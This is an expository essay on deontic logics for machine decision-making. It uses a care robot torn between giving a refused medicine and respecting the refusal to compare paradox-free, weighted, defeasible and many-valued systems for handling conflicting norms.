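Most methods of weighing moral theories need a score for every option, whereas deontic logic starts from norms. Its basic operator is O, for "it is obligatory that". If *g* stands for "the robot gives the dose", then O*g* means that the robot ought to give it. Logicians usually define two other operators from O. F*g* means that giving the dose is forbidden, and is defined as O¬*g*, where ¬ means "not". P*g* means that giving the dose is permitted, which is to say not forbidden.

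Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter (2023), in *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints*, present standard deontic logic, the best-known system, as classical logic with three additions:

- Every logical truth is obligatory.
- If O(*p* → *q*) and O*p*, then O*q*. The arrow means "if … then", and logicians call this axiom K.
- If O*p*, then not O¬*p*. This axiom, D, rules out conflicts between obligations.

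The first two additions yield closure under consequence, the rule that if *p* logically implies *q*, then O*p* implies O*q*. Closure has odd effects even without a conflict. In Ross's paradox, the obligation to post a letter implies an obligation to post it or burn it, which you could meet by burning it.

One way to picture the system is through ideal worlds, where everybody does everything they ought to do. An act is obligatory if it happens in every ideal world, and axiom D guarantees that at least one ideal world exists.

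### How two obligations make everything obligatory

Suppose the doctor cannot be reached, so only the dose will protect the patient's health. N1 then makes it obligatory to give the dose, and N2 makes it obligatory not to. Let *q* be any statement, such as "the robot floods the bathroom". The following derivation does not use axiom D.

| Line | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | O*g* | N1 |
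| 2 | O¬*g* | N2 |
| 3 | *g* → (¬*g* → (*g* ∧ ¬*g*)) | Logical truth (∧ means "and") |
| 4 | O*g* → O(¬*g* → (*g* ∧ ¬*g*)) | Line 3, closure |
| 5 | O(¬*g* → (*g* ∧ ¬*g*)) | Lines 1 and 4 |
| 6 | O(*g* ∧ ¬*g*) | Lines 2 and 5, axiom K |
| 7 | (*g* ∧ ¬*g*) → *q* | Explosion in classical logic |
| 8 | O(*g* ∧ ¬*g*) → O*q* | Line 7, closure |
| 9 | O*q* | Lines 6 and 8 |

Lines 3 to 6 combine two obligations into a single obligation to do both things, a step called agglomeration. Here the result is an obligation to do the impossible. By closure, this implies an obligation to do anything at all, including flooding the bathroom, which is called deontic explosion. In terms of ideal worlds, no world satisfies both norms, so there are no ideal worlds, and every statement is trivially true in all of them.

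Axiom D causes trouble even sooner, because applying it to line 1 gives ¬O¬*g*, which contradicts line 2. Classical logic then lets you derive every statement, including that the doctor is standing in the room. If the robot looked up its duties with a theorem prover for standard deontic logic, it would get yes as the answer to every question. Deleting the axiom would not be enough, because the nine lines above never use it.

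To stop the derivation, you have to reject one of its steps. Paraconsistent logics reject line 7. Repairs that keep classical logic reject agglomeration, restrict closure, or deny that lines 1 and 2 can hold together.

### Obligations that do not combine

Brian Chellas's minimal deontic logic drops agglomeration. It replaces the single set of ideal worlds with a family of sets, and an act is obligatory if the set of worlds where it happens belongs to the family. The family never includes the empty set, and any superset of a member is also a member. The robot's family could include both the set of worlds where it gives the dose and the set where it does not. Both obligations then hold, but the logic does not derive an obligation to both give and withhold the dose, so the conflict does not make every other act obligatory.

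Without agglomeration, the robot also cannot draw some inferences it needs. Suppose it ought either to call the doctor or to record the refusal, and it ought not to call the doctor. It therefore ought to record the refusal, but it can reach that conclusion only by combining the two obligations.

A natural compromise, combining obligations only when both can be met, brings the explosion back. By closure, the obligation to give the dose implies an obligation to give the dose or flood the bathroom. The robot could meet that obligation without giving the dose, so the compromise lets us combine it with the obligation not to give the dose. The robot now ought to withhold the dose and flood the bathroom, and by closure it ought to flood the bathroom.

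Lou Goble, who had worked on logics without agglomeration, later proposed restricting closure so that an obligation passes to its consequences only if the obligatory act is also permitted. Because N2 forbids the dose, the robot can no longer derive an obligation to either give the dose or flood the bathroom.

These logics keep one conflict between obligations from making everything obligatory, so the robot can still reason about whether to keep the patient's secret. They don't help it decide whether to give the medicine, which it still both ought and ought not to give.

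### Norms that defeat other norms

Another way to resolve a conflict is to let one norm defeat the other, so that only one obligation remains. John Horty treats norms as default rules, which hold unless something defeats them, and ranks them by priority. Agata Ciabattoni and Björn Lellmann have written proof systems in which specific norms defeat general ones. *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2024) lists three principles that designers of multi-agent systems commonly use: prefer the more specific norm, the more recent one, or the one from the higher authority.

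Their own calculus derives a speaker's wishes from a series of remarks. Obligations extend to more general acts, so "wear a helmet" implies "wear head protection", while prohibitions extend to more specific acts, so "do not help me cook" covers helping with the vegetables. Later remarks can block these inferences. For example, if your sister told you weeks ago not to help her cook but now asks you to help with the vegetables, you should help.

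Olson and colleagues also argue that some apparent conflicts are not real. Having to cook on Monday does not mean you must help someone else cook, so helping can still be optional. N1 and N2 likewise do not conflict while the doctor can be reached, because a phone call satisfies both.

When obligations clash, the three principles can lead to different answers. The most recent instruction might be the patient's refusal or a phone call from a worried daughter. The authority principle works only if someone has ranked the patient, the family and the law.

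Specificity depends on how the designer phrased the norms. In an example from Piazza and Sabatini (2025), *A Logic for Default Deontic Reasoning*, you ought not to kill Fido if Fido is a dog, but you ought to if Fido is a dog and is attacking a child. The second norm has all the conditions of the first and one more, so it is more specific and takes precedence. If N1 covers every patient and N2 covers patients who refuse, then N2 is more specific and the robot accepts the refusal. If the designer had instead restricted N1 to patients in danger, neither norm would be more specific, because a patient can be in danger without refusing or refuse without being in danger.

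Hatschka and colleagues let the designer set priorities directly, using answer set programming, in which a solver searches for consistent sets of conclusions. Each norm is a constraint that the solver may break for a penalty, and each penalty has a level and a weight. The solver minimises the penalties at the highest level first and uses lower levels only to break ties. In one of their examples, a parent has promised to meet a friend for dinner, but her child needs to go to hospital. Helping the child is at level 3 and dinner is at level 2, so the only solution contains an obligation to help the child. Within a level, the weights of several lesser duties can add up to the weight of a greater one.

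In this program, an agent always fulfills its obligations, so the duty to meet the friend disappears instead of remaining as a broken duty. But a broken duty can matter later, for instance if the parent owes the friend an apology.

Sometimes designers also have to rank sets of norms. In *Building Jiminy Cricket*, Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre (2019) describe a smart home that detects a teenager smoking marijuana. The law requires the home to alert the police, the parents want it to alert only them, and the manufacturer wants to protect its customers' privacy. These norms yield two consistent sets of arguments, one for calling the police and one against. Each norm serves certain values, and in the example legality ranks highest and health lowest. The home calls the police if designers compare the sets by their most important value, but the sets tie if designers use the least important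 value, because both serve health. So even with a complete ranking of values, designers still have to choose how to compare sets.

### Norms as rules

Line 1 of the derivation treats N1 as a statement that could be true or false, whereas David Makinson and Leendert van der Torre's input/output logic treats norms as rules. Farjami (2024) explains in *AI Alignment and Normative Reasoning* that each norm is a pair (*a*, *x*), meaning that *x* is obligatory given condition *a*. The logic takes the facts as input and returns the obligations.

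This does not prevent explosion by itself. If the facts trigger one rule for giving the dose and another against it, every statement still follows classically from the combined output. Makinson and van der Torre therefore added constraints, under which the robot considers the largest sets of norms whose outputs are consistent and works out its obligations for each set separately.

While the doctor can be reached, the robot can obey any two of its norms but not all three. N1 and N2 lead to option C, calling the doctor. N1 and N3 lead to A, the covert dose, and N2 and N3 lead to B, simply accepting the refusal. So the logic returns the three options the robot started with. When the doctor can't be reached, two sets remain, N1 with N3 and N2 with N3. A cautious robot that accepts only what follows from both sets will keep the patient's secret but have no duty either way about the dose. A bolder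 robot may pick either set.

Farjami describes a different version, which draws the consequences of each output separately and never combines them. Like Chellas's logic, it contains both "give" and "do not give" but not their conjunction. Farjami presents it mainly as a logic of permission and leaves open whether it also suits obligations.

Piazza and Sabatini turn norms into default rules with their own conditions and constraints. A rule applies if its conditions hold and nothing rules out its constraints. Each line of a proof records these conditions and constraints, and a derivation that fails the checks does not count as a proof. In Plato's *Euthyphro*, a man dishonours his father by prosecuting him for murder. The calculus can prove separately that he ought to prosecute and that he ought not to dishonour his father, but the derivation of both duties together fails.

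The care robot could likewise derive, in separate proofs, that it ought to give the dose and that it ought not to. Piazza and Sabatini defend this credulous approach by arguing that a sceptical reasoner would discard viable obligations too early. The approach seems reasonable for listing the duties that bear on a case, but it would be a poor rule for acting, because the robot could justify a covert dose by citing the first proof and ignoring the second.

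The same rules can handle presumptions about facts. In one of their examples, an adult is presumed to have a job unless she is a university student, and this presumption triggers a duty to file a tax form. A designer could similarly let the robot presume that a patient who pushes the cup away has refused, unless she is half asleep.

### Minimising weighted violations

*A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making*, by Thorsten Engesser and Agata Ciabattoni, keeps both conflicting obligations and then weighs how bad it would be to break each. It builds on Chellas's logic but allows only simple statements as the content of an obligation. You can write "give the dose" and "call the doctor", but not "give the dose or call the doctor". This restriction rules out Ross's paradox, because an obligation cannot contain "post it or burn it". It also lets a program treat "it is obligatory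 to give the dose" as a single unanalysed symbol and reason with ordinary propositional logic. The same act can be both obligatory and forbidden without contradiction.

The explicit conditions of norms can refer to an agent's beliefs, and the logic distinguishes between believing something and being unable to rule it out. Suppose the patient, half asleep, pushes the cup away, and the robot neither believes that she refused nor can rule it out. N2 would apply if it forbade the dose when the robot *cannot rule out* a refusal, but not if it forbade the dose only when the robot *believes* she has refused. Both versions treat her refusal as a yes-or-no matter that the robot is unsure about, although a gesture like this may be a borderline case.

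Each norm has a whole-number weight. A decision costs the total weight of the norms it breaks, and the agent picks the cheapest decision. Give N1, N2 and N3 the weights 3, 5 and 1. Because N1 cannot contain "or", the designer has to write it as a conditional: if you are not calling the doctor, give the dose. The costs are:

| Decision | Norms broken | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A: give the medicine covertly | N2 | 5 |
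| B: accept the refusal | N1 | 3 |
| C: accept the refusal and call the doctor | N3 | 1 |
| Give the medicine covertly and call the doctor | N2, N3 | 6 |

The robot calls the doctor. If the doctor is unavailable, only A and B remain, and the robot accepts the refusal, with a penalty of 3. The dose is still both obligatory and forbidden, but the robot now has a reason to withhold it.

Weights also help with duties that arise only because an agent has broken another duty, which logicians call contrary-to-duty obligations. Standard deontic logic handles these badly. Suppose a house must have no fence, but if it has one, the fence must be white. Because a white fence is a fence, closure turns the second duty into a duty to have a fence, which contradicts the first. With weights, the designer can add a norm of weight 2 that if the robot gives a covert dose, it must record the dose. A recorded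 covert dose then carries a penalty of 5, and an unrecorded one carries a penalty of 7.

#### What the agent believes and what is true

The decision with the lowest penalty given what an agent believes can differ from the one with the lowest penalty given the facts. Engesser and Ciabattoni illustrate this with a self-driving car that has an emergency vehicle behind it. One norm, with weight 1, requires the car to move right when an emergency vehicle approaches. Another, with weight 2, forbids moving right if a cyclist is there. The car cannot tell whether there is a cyclist. Staying put carries a penalty of 1, and moving right carries a penalty of 2 in the worst case. Decisions are always compared by their worst case, so the car stays put, which is the subjective optimum. If there is in fact no cyclist, the objective optimum is to move right.

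Engesser and Ciabattoni prove that the two optima coincide when the problem is *local* and the agent's beliefs are *truthful*. A problem is local if the agent has a settled belief about whether each norm holds, each norm's condition refers only to the agent's own beliefs, and each norm's content is either up to the agent or something it has a settled belief about. The agent's beliefs are truthful if they are correct about matters outside its control.

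They show how to make the car's problem local by rewriting the norms. The car must now move right if it believes an emergency vehicle is coming and can rule out a cyclist, and must not if it cannot rule one out. Staying put now carries no penalty on either measure. But the road is as empty as before, and the emergency vehicle is still stuck behind the car. The two optima agree because the new norms no longer require the car to move. The rewriting may be fair, since nobody can act on facts they don't have, but it makes the objective optimum a weaker standard.

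The worst-case assumption deserves more suspicion. Suppose the doctor cannot be reached and N2 applies only if the patient has actually refused. A robot that is 99% sure she has not refused still counts the full penalty of 5 against giving the dose, so it withholds the dose and incurs a penalty of 3. The expected penalty for giving it would be only 0.05. Engesser and Ciabattoni reject averaging because the possible situations need not be equally likely. That is a good reason not to assign them equal probabilities, but not a reason to ignore probabilities the agent has. Maximin has a similar fault when applied to moral theories.

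#### Handing the problem to a solver

For local problems, a program can quickly translate the search for the best decision into weighted partial MaxSAT, a standard optimisation problem for which mature solvers exist. The solver looks for an assignment of true and false to a list of variables. It must satisfy every hard constraint, and it may break soft constraints at a price. For the robot, let *t* stand for "the robot calls the doctor", and let *v*₁, *v*₂ and *v*₃ stand for violations of the three norms. The hard constraints are:

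- *v*₁ is true exactly when *g* and *t* are both false.
- *v*₂ is true exactly when *g* is true.
- *v*₃ is true exactly when *t* is true.

The soft constraints are that *v*₁, *v*₂ and *v*₃ should be false, with weights 3, 5 and 1. The best assignment makes *t* true and *g* false, which is option C. If the doctor cannot be reached, you add the hard constraint that *t* is false.

Engesser and Ciabattoni prove that the solver's best assignments correspond exactly to the subjectively optimal decisions, and also to the objectively optimal ones if the agent's beliefs are truthful. The proof assumes that at least one decision is possible and that every possible decision is consistent with the facts and norms. They had not yet implemented the translation. Even with a quick translation, the solver may be slow, since MaxSAT problems can be hard.

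The translation covers only local problems, so it excludes agents under moral uncertainty. An agent that is undecided about whether N2 is a valid norm has no settled belief about it, so its problem is not local. The language can express that the agent does not know whether N2 is valid, but not the agent's credence that it is. Engesser and Ciabattoni list the extension to non-local problems as an immediate goal.

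### Obligation as expected value

*From Actions to Obligations* (Cignarale, 2026) defines obligation using numerical values. In its system, Deontic Action Model Logic, every possible world has a whole number that measures how desirable it is. For each available action, the agent works out which worlds would be possible afterwards and averages their values, treating the worlds as equally likely. An action is obligatory if no alternative has a higher average.

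The main test is a well-known puzzle in which ten miners are trapped in one of two shafts as floodwater rises. You don't know which shaft they are in, and you have enough sandbags to block only one. Blocking the right shaft saves all ten, blocking the wrong one saves nobody, and blocking neither saves nine. If the miners are equally likely to be in either shaft, blocking one saves five on average, so you ought to block neither, even though blocking the right shaft would save more. Jill's choice of the safe drug has the same structure.

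The logic can also derive a duty to share information. Alice must choose between two drugs for a patient. The first almost always works, unless the patient has an allergy that makes it useless. The second works 40% of the time either way. Alice does not know whether the patient has the allergy, so the first drug averages 50 against the second's 40, and she ought to give the first. Her colleague Bethany knows that the patient is allergic. If Bethany tells her, the first drug drops to 0 and Alice ought to give the second, so Bethany ought to tell her.

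Alice's average of 50 for the first drug assumes that all possible worlds are equally likely, so it changes with how finely you divide them. Suppose there are two kinds of allergy, either of which would make the first drug useless. Alice now considers three worlds possible, with values of 100, 0 and 0. The average falls to about 33, so she ought to give the second drug, even though she has learned nothing new about her patient. My Favourite Theory has the same weakness if you divide a moral theory into versions. Cignarale plans to add probabilities, which would solve this problem.

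The published axiom for negated conditions also needs a correction. It would make blocking shaft A obligatory given a contradiction, even though blocking shaft A is not obligatory. The axiom should also require that the action has the highest average.

Cignarale's worlds differ in their facts, but suppose we let one world stand for the welfare theory being right and another for the autonomy theory being right. The care robot's averages are then −5 for A, 5 for B and 6.5 for C, so it ought to call the doctor. (The logic does not allow negative values, but adding 20 to every score removes them without changing the order.) This is expected choiceworthiness with a credence of 0.5 in each theory. Conflicting obligations can arise only when two actions tie for the highest average, and Cignarale leaves those cases unresolved. The logic does not represent the conflict between N1 and N2, because it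 records only the values of outcomes, not which norms the robot broke.

### Whether the numbers are an objection

Deontic logic seemed to offer a way to avoid scoring options, but the proposals that give the robot the clearest instructions rely on weights or values. This problem is more serious the more the decision depends on the exact numbers.

Each of the care robot's three main options breaks exactly one norm, so only the order of the weights matters. With weights of 30, 31 and 29, the robot would still call the doctor, and it would still accept the refusal if the doctor were out of reach. Expected choiceworthiness needs more information, namely six scores, two credences and an exchange rate between the theories.

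Exact weights start to matter when an option breaks several norms at once. Suppose a fourth norm forbids disturbing the doctor at night, and it is now night. The norms broken by calling then have a total weight of 1 plus the weight of the new norm. If the new norm's weight is below 2, the robot still calls. If it is above 2, the robot accepts the refusal and does nothing more. Somebody has to decide whether breaking a confidence and waking the doctor are together worse than neglecting the patient's health. If the norms come from different sources, such as the law and the patient, this decision again raises the problem of finding a common scale.

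Ranking norms in strict levels, like those that Hatschka and colleagues use, appears to avoid this, but it is also a judgement about relative importance. It is an extreme one, because no number of minor breaches can outweigh a major one. If N1 and N2 are on a higher level than the other two norms, the robot calls the doctor no matter how many minor norms it breaks. Giving the higher norms very large weights could produce the same result. With a hundred minor norms of weight 1, a weight of 101 for N1 would be enough.

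The numbers show that deontic logic cannot replace weighing, but they are not a good objection to using it. Without any ranking or weights, input/output logic returned all three of the robot's options. The logic is still useful because it determines which norms apply and which of them each option breaks, and the designer needs only one weight per norm. An engineer can also trace a bad decision to a particular norm or weight.

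Using one weight per norm has drawbacks too. Breaking N1 carries a penalty of 3 whether the patient misses a vitamin pill or her insulin, unless the designer writes a separate norm for each degree of danger. A single weight also combines a norm's importance with its probability of being valid. One designer might give N2 a weight of 5 because it is certainly valid and moderately important, and another because it has an even chance of being valid and would deserve a weight of 10 if it were. A new argument about whether N2 is valid ought to change the second designer's weight much more than the first's, but the robot stores only the 5, so it cannot distinguish the two cases.

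## Logics with three or four values

Deontic logics usually treat "the patient has refused" as either true or false, even if the robot cannot tell which. A three-valued logic has a further truth value for cases that are not settled. The best-known tables for such a logic come from the American logician Stephen Kleene, who introduced them in 1938. With 1 for true, 0 for false and ½ for the third value, the tables for "and" (∧) and "or" (∨) are:

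| ∧ | 0 | ½ | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **½** | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| **1** | 0 | ½ | 1 |

| ∨ | 0 | ½ | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | ½ | 1 |
| **½** | ½ | ½ | 1 |
| **1** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The strong Kleene tables use the same arithmetic as classical logic. "And" takes the lower value, "or" takes the higher, and "not" subtracts the value from 1, which swaps 1 and 0 and leaves ½ unchanged.

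If "the patient has refused" has the value ½ and "the doctor cannot be reached" has the value 1, joining them with "and" gives ½, while "or" gives 1 because the combined statement is true whether or not the patient refused. The tables give 0 or 1 only when no later discovery about the ½s could change the result, so a robot can act on those results while other questions are still unresolved.

### What the third value means

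The tables leave the meaning of ½ open, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Many-Valued Logic* points out. Kleene used it to mean "undefined" because he needed a value for computations that never produce an output. Fulda, in *A Classicist's Note on Two-, Three-, and Four-Valued Logic*, reads it as "unknown". Some theorists of vagueness use it for borderline statements that are neither true nor false. Graham Priest uses the same tables with ½ meaning "both true and false", to deal with paradoxes such as "this sentence is false".

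At the bedside, each reading calls for something different:

| Reading of ½ | What may have happened | What the robot should do |
|---|---|---|
| Undefined | The program that interprets her gestures has not returned a result | Restart it, or stop waiting after a set time |
| Unknown | The robot was in another room | Ask her, or check a recording |
| Neither | She pushed the cup away while half asleep | Stop investigating and have someone decide how to treat borderline refusals |
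| Both | She said no while holding out her hand for the pill | Treat her as having refused and as not having refused, and deal with the clash |

The value is ½ in every row, so the robot cannot use the tables to work out which row it is in.

The reading of ½ also determines which values are designated, meaning good enough to assert. Only 1 is designated if ½ means "neither", but ½ is designated too if it means "both", as in Priest's logic LP. Suppose the robot has N2, which forbids the dose if the patient has refused, and another norm that requires the dose if she has not. When "she has refused" is ½, so is "she has not refused". A robot that applies a norm only when its condition has the value 1 will apply neither norm and have no instructions, while one that also accepts ½ will apply both and have contradictory instructions. A cautious designer might let ½ trigger prohibitions but not commands,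 so that the robot withholds the dose. That policy seems sensible, but it comes from a view about which mistakes are worse, not from the truth tables, which are the same for all three robots.

Strong Kleene logic is an awkward fit for "unknown", though people often use it that way. Suppose the robot must write a note whether or not the patient refused, and the designer writes the condition as "she has refused or she has not refused". If the refusal is unknown, the condition has value ½, and a robot that acts only on value 1 doesn't write the note. Yet if refusing is a yes-or-no matter, the condition is true either way. The tables compute a compound's value from the values of its parts alone, and those values don't show that one part is the negation of the other.

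Reading ½ as nonsense, such as a corrupted sensor message, does require different tables, because it is then natural to treat any compound that contains nonsense as nonsense too. If "she has refused" is nonsense, "She has refused or the doctor cannot be reached" is no longer true when the doctor cannot be reached.

### Belnap's four values

Since "neither" and "both" call for different responses, a designer may want a separate value for each. Michael Dunn and Nuel Belnap developed the standard logic of this kind in the 1970s. Belnap imagined a computer that collects statements from several users, who may contradict one another. The computer marks a statement *true* if users have only affirmed it, *false* if they have only denied it, *neither* if nobody has mentioned it, and *both* if some have affirmed it and others have denied it.

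A conjunction counts as true if both parts count as true, and as false if at least one part counts as false. A statement marked *both* counts as true and also as false. This gives the following table for "and":

| ∧ | true | false | neither | both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **true** | true | false | neither | both |
| **false** | false | false | false | false |
| **neither** | neither | false | neither | false |
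| **both** | both | false | false | both |

The odd entries are those that combine *neither* with *both*. Suppose a nurse tells the robot that the patient has refused, the patient's daughter tells it that the patient has not, and nobody mentions whether the patient has skipped breakfast. "She has refused and skipped breakfast" is then *false*. It counts as false because the daughter denied the first part, and nobody affirmed the second, so it cannot also count as true.

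The matching rule makes "she has refused or skipped breakfast" plainly *true*. If a norm requires the robot to withhold the medicine under that condition, the robot will do so with no sign that the only evidence is a disputed report. A designer who wants to know about disputes therefore has to check the values of a condition's parts as well as its overall value.

Because the logic is paraconsistent, the robot cannot infer from conflicting reports about the refusal that the front door is open. It also has a reason to collect more reports when a claim's value is *neither*, and to check the reports it already has when the value is *both*.

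Belnap's values record what the computer has been told, which may differ from the facts. Fulda makes a similar distinction, using two values for reality, three for what people know about it and four for what they believe. A designer can therefore use Belnap's logic while holding that every patient has either refused or not. Similarly, a statement marked *neither* is not necessarily a borderline case.

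### Good, bad and neutral actions

Another family of logics gives the extra values to actions and leaves statements true or false. The Polish logicians Kulicki and Trypuz, in *Doing the right things*, trace it to a 1953 paper by Jerzy Kalinowski, who held that norms are true or false depending on the moral value of the actions they are about:

| Action | Permitted | Obligatory | Forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
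| Good | Yes | Yes | No |
| Neutral | Yes | No | No |
| Bad | No | No | Yes |

Not doing a good action is bad, not doing a bad action is good, and not doing a neutral action is neutral. Every good action is therefore obligatory, and none can go beyond duty.

Kalinowski called a type of action "neutral" if it is good in some circumstances and bad in others, though each particular act is always one or the other. If medicating patients covertly is neutral in this sense, a robot should look closely at the circumstances before doing it. But the table classifies it as permitted, just like a harmless action such as opening the curtains.

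In 1961 M. Fisher extended Kalinowski's logic to combined actions. Fisher's table for doing two things at once is:

| Combined with | Bad | Neutral | Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bad** | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| **Neutral** | Bad | Neutral | Good |
| **Good** | Bad | Good | Good |

An action with several components is bad if any component is bad, and otherwise good if at least one is good. Fisher's rule for free choice reverses this priority, so a choice between a good action and a bad one is good and therefore obligatory. This brings back Ross's paradox, in which an obligation to mail a letter implies an obligation to mail it or burn it.

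Covert dosing is good because it protects the patient's health and bad because it overrides her refusal, so Fisher's table makes it bad. Kulicki and Trypuz wanted to explore an alternative on which a mixture of good and bad is neutral. They found that three values are not enough for this. Writing + for combination, and keeping Fisher's other entries, they get two different results from the same three components:

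- (good + good) + bad = good + bad = neutral
- good + (good + bad) = good + neutral = good

The operation is not associative, so the result depends on how the components are grouped. Suppose N1 and the family's instructions both favour the dose, and N2 forbids it. If a robot first merges N1 with the family's instructions, it will classify the dose as neutral. If it first merges the family's instructions with N2, it will classify the dose as obligatory. A designer would not want the result to depend on the order in which the program reads its norms.

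Restoring associativity with only three values requires making good + neutral equal neutral. But then any body of norms with no rule about medicine, such as parking regulations, would cancel the duty to give it.

Kulicki and Trypuz solve the problem by splitting the neutral value in two. An action is neutral if no norm applies to it, and conflicting if it has both an obligatory and a forbidden component. You can think of each value as a set of verdicts. The set is empty for a neutral action, contains one verdict for an obligatory or forbidden action, and contains both for a conflicting one. Combining two values means pooling their verdicts, and the order doesn't matter. In the example, the dose is conflicting either way.

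The four values resemble Belnap's, but pooling them differs from joining statements with "and". In Belnap's table, joining *true* and *false* with "and" gives *false*, whereas pooling *obligatory* and *forbidden* gives *conflicting*. Pooling also ignores how many norms are on each side, so five norms in favour of an action and one against it produce the same value as one on each side.

Kulicki and Trypuz also describe a table in which the combination of good and bad may take any of the three original values, depending on how good the good part is and how bad the bad part is. This is probably more accurate for most conflicts, but it leaves the robot without an answer until somebody supplies those quantities.

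### Three verdicts on the covert dose

Kulicki and Trypuz (2016), in *Multivalued Logics for Conflicting Norms*, turned these ideas into three complete systems. Their example is Sophocles' *Antigone*, in which King Creon forbids Antigone to bury her brother and the law of the gods requires her to. For the care robot, suppose the doctor is out of reach, so it must either give the medicine covertly or accept the refusal. Each action complies with one of N1 and N2 and breaks the other. The systems give these verdicts:

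| System | Rule for obligatory + forbidden | Covert dose | Accepting the refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Optimistic | Obligatory | Obligatory | Obligatory |
| Neutral | Conflicting, which counts as neutral | Neither | Neither |

The pessimistic system uses Fisher's table. Kulicki and Trypuz proved that each system is sound and complete, meaning its axioms yield exactly the formulas its tables make valid. One axiom of the neutral system needed a small correction, because it covered an obligatory component followed by a forbidden one but not the reverse.

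None of these systems ranks one action above the other. Being able to reach the doctor would not help. Calling protects the patient's health but breaks N3, so it also has an obligatory and a forbidden component and gets the same verdict as the other two options. These systems therefore cannot identify the call as the best option, as weighted norms and expected choiceworthiness both did.

Kulicki and Trypuz accept that no logic can tell an agent what to do in a genuine dilemma, and they offer their systems as ways of judging what the agent did. On the pessimistic view, Antigone does wrong whatever she chooses. On the optimistic view, she does right as long as she follows one of the conflicting laws. On the neutral view, she is also free of guilt, and any blame belongs to those who made the norms. A hospital could use the systems to audit a robot's decisions, but the choice of system would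 largely determine the findings. A pessimistic audit would record a violation after every dilemma, while an optimistic one would record none if the robot had followed one of the conflicting norms each time.

In the pessimistic system, accepting the refusal is not the complement of giving the dose, though a programmer could easily assume it is. If the dose is forbidden, its complement is obligatory. Accepting the refusal is also forbidden, so if it were that complement, it would be both obligatory and forbidden, which the system does not allow. Kulicki and Trypuz avoid the contradiction by treating "accept the refusal, in breach of N1" and "do not give the dose, in breach of N2" as separate descriptions. A program that treated them as the same would become inconsistent in exactly the cases the system is meant for.

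The neutral system is riskier in practice because it classifies a conflicting action as permitted. A planner that rules out only forbidden actions would therefore keep the covert dose as an option, with the same status as opening the curtains.

### Conflicts that stand until someone ranks the sources

Glavaničová and Pascucci (2020), in *A Realistic View on Normative Conflicts*, object that the neutral system does not distinguish a conflict from an indifferent choice. Richard may walk through the centre of Bayreuth today or not, and it makes no difference which he does. But if he has promised to meet his friends there at three o'clock and his supervisor at the university at the same time, going to the centre is both obligatory and forbidden. If the logic treats this case like the walk, Richard has no reason to decide whose appointments take priority in future.

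They make the same point about engineering. If tests of a self-driving car's software produce incompatible instructions for the same scenario, the engineer should first report the inconsistency, even without knowing how to fix it. Wright, in *A Deontic Logic for Programming Rightful Machines*, argues similarly from Kant's philosophy of law that a logic for machines should expose conflicts between legal duties so that people can resolve them by qualifying the duties.

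Within a single body of norms, Glavaničová and Pascucci's realistic system combines values with the same table as the neutral system. They change what the conflicting value means:

| Is a conflicting action … | Neutral system | Realistic system |
|---|---|---|
| obligatory? | No | Yes |
| forbidden? | No | Yes |
| permitted? | Yes | No |

Here too, how the values are read matters more than the table. A planner that rules out forbidden actions will now rule out both giving the covert dose and accepting the refusal, so the designer at least learns that something is wrong. The conflict does not spread, so the robot has no duty to flood the bathroom. A smaller oddity comes from how Glavaničová and Pascucci treat combinations, which stand for doing two things together. Combining an obligatory action with a neutral one gives an obligatory action, so if the robot must give the dose, "give the dose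 and hum" is obligatory as well.

The realistic system also records where each norm comes from. A designer can rank some sources above others and leave other pairs unranked. If two sources are ranked, the action takes its value from the higher one; otherwise, the values combine as before and any conflict remains. For example, if N2 comes from the law and N1 from the care company, and the designer ranks the law higher, the covert dose is only forbidden. Without that ranking, it is both obligatory and forbidden.

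Ranking sources does not help with conflicts inside a single source, such as two incompatible promises to the same person. In that case, Glavaničová and Pascucci recommend revising the source or adding a rule to it for such conflicts.

Their merging rule is too strong in letting the higher source prevail even when it gives the action the value neutral. Suppose the law ranks above the patient's wishes and does not regulate whether the robot may tell her daughter about the medicine. Merging the two sources makes telling the daughter neutral and discards the patient's request for secrecy (N3). If the designer has ranked all the sources in a single order, an easy repair is to follow the highest source that has a norm about the action. But sometimes the law deliberately leaves people free to do something, and the designer may then want the law's neutrality to prevail. The value neutral does not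 distinguish explicit permission from the absence of any rule, and Kulicki and Trypuz leave open how to treat an action that one system explicitly permits and another forbids.

A similar ranking appears in *Springdrift* (2026), a system for running agents built on language models. It labels each norm required, ought or indifferent and assigns it to one of 14 levels, with ethics at the top, then law, and aesthetics at the bottom. Its rules, which draw on Lawrence Becker's modern version of Stoic ethics, apply in a fixed order. They first discard norms that are impossible to follow and norms marked indifferent. Then the higher level prevails, and within a level "required" prevails over "ought". Because the rules discard indifferent norms before comparing levels, an indifferent norm at a high level cannot cancel a duty at a lower one. However, if a designer marks both N1 and N2 as ethical requirements,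 the rules do not determine which prevails. *Springdrift* describes the component as experimental and does not claim that long-lived agents need it.

### The Deontic Machine

The main attempt to apply this family of logics to a machine is the "Deontic Machine" for self-driving cars. *Judging Actions on the Basis of Prima Facie Duties* (Kulicki and Trypuz, 2019) describes it as a formal model for moral decisions by autonomous agents. The model combines Kulicki and Trypuz's many-valued logic with the view of the philosopher W. D. Ross (not the Ross of the letter paradox) that people have several basic duties, each binding unless a weightier one overrides it in the case at hand. They implemented the model in Prolog, a language in which the programmer writes facts and rules and the computer derives answers from them.

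Kulicki and Trypuz tested these ideas on worked examples of moral and legal conflicts that a car might face. In their abstract, they propose the model as a way to control or assess a car's behaviour, but report no trial on a road, in a simulator or on recorded driving data. The examples show that a computer can do the reasoning once somebody has described the situation and labelled the actions. Producing those descriptions from a car's cameras in time to use them is probably harder, and the examples don't show that a car could do it.

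### The third value as a signal to ask a human

The most promising use of a third or fourth value may be to signal that the machine should stop and ask someone. A robot that gets ½ for "the patient has refused", or "conflicting" for the covert dose, could phone the doctor. This is better than rounding ½ to true or false, because a person may be able to deal with the unclear cases. With separate values for "neither" and "both", the robot can also tell the doctor whether its information is missing or contradictory.

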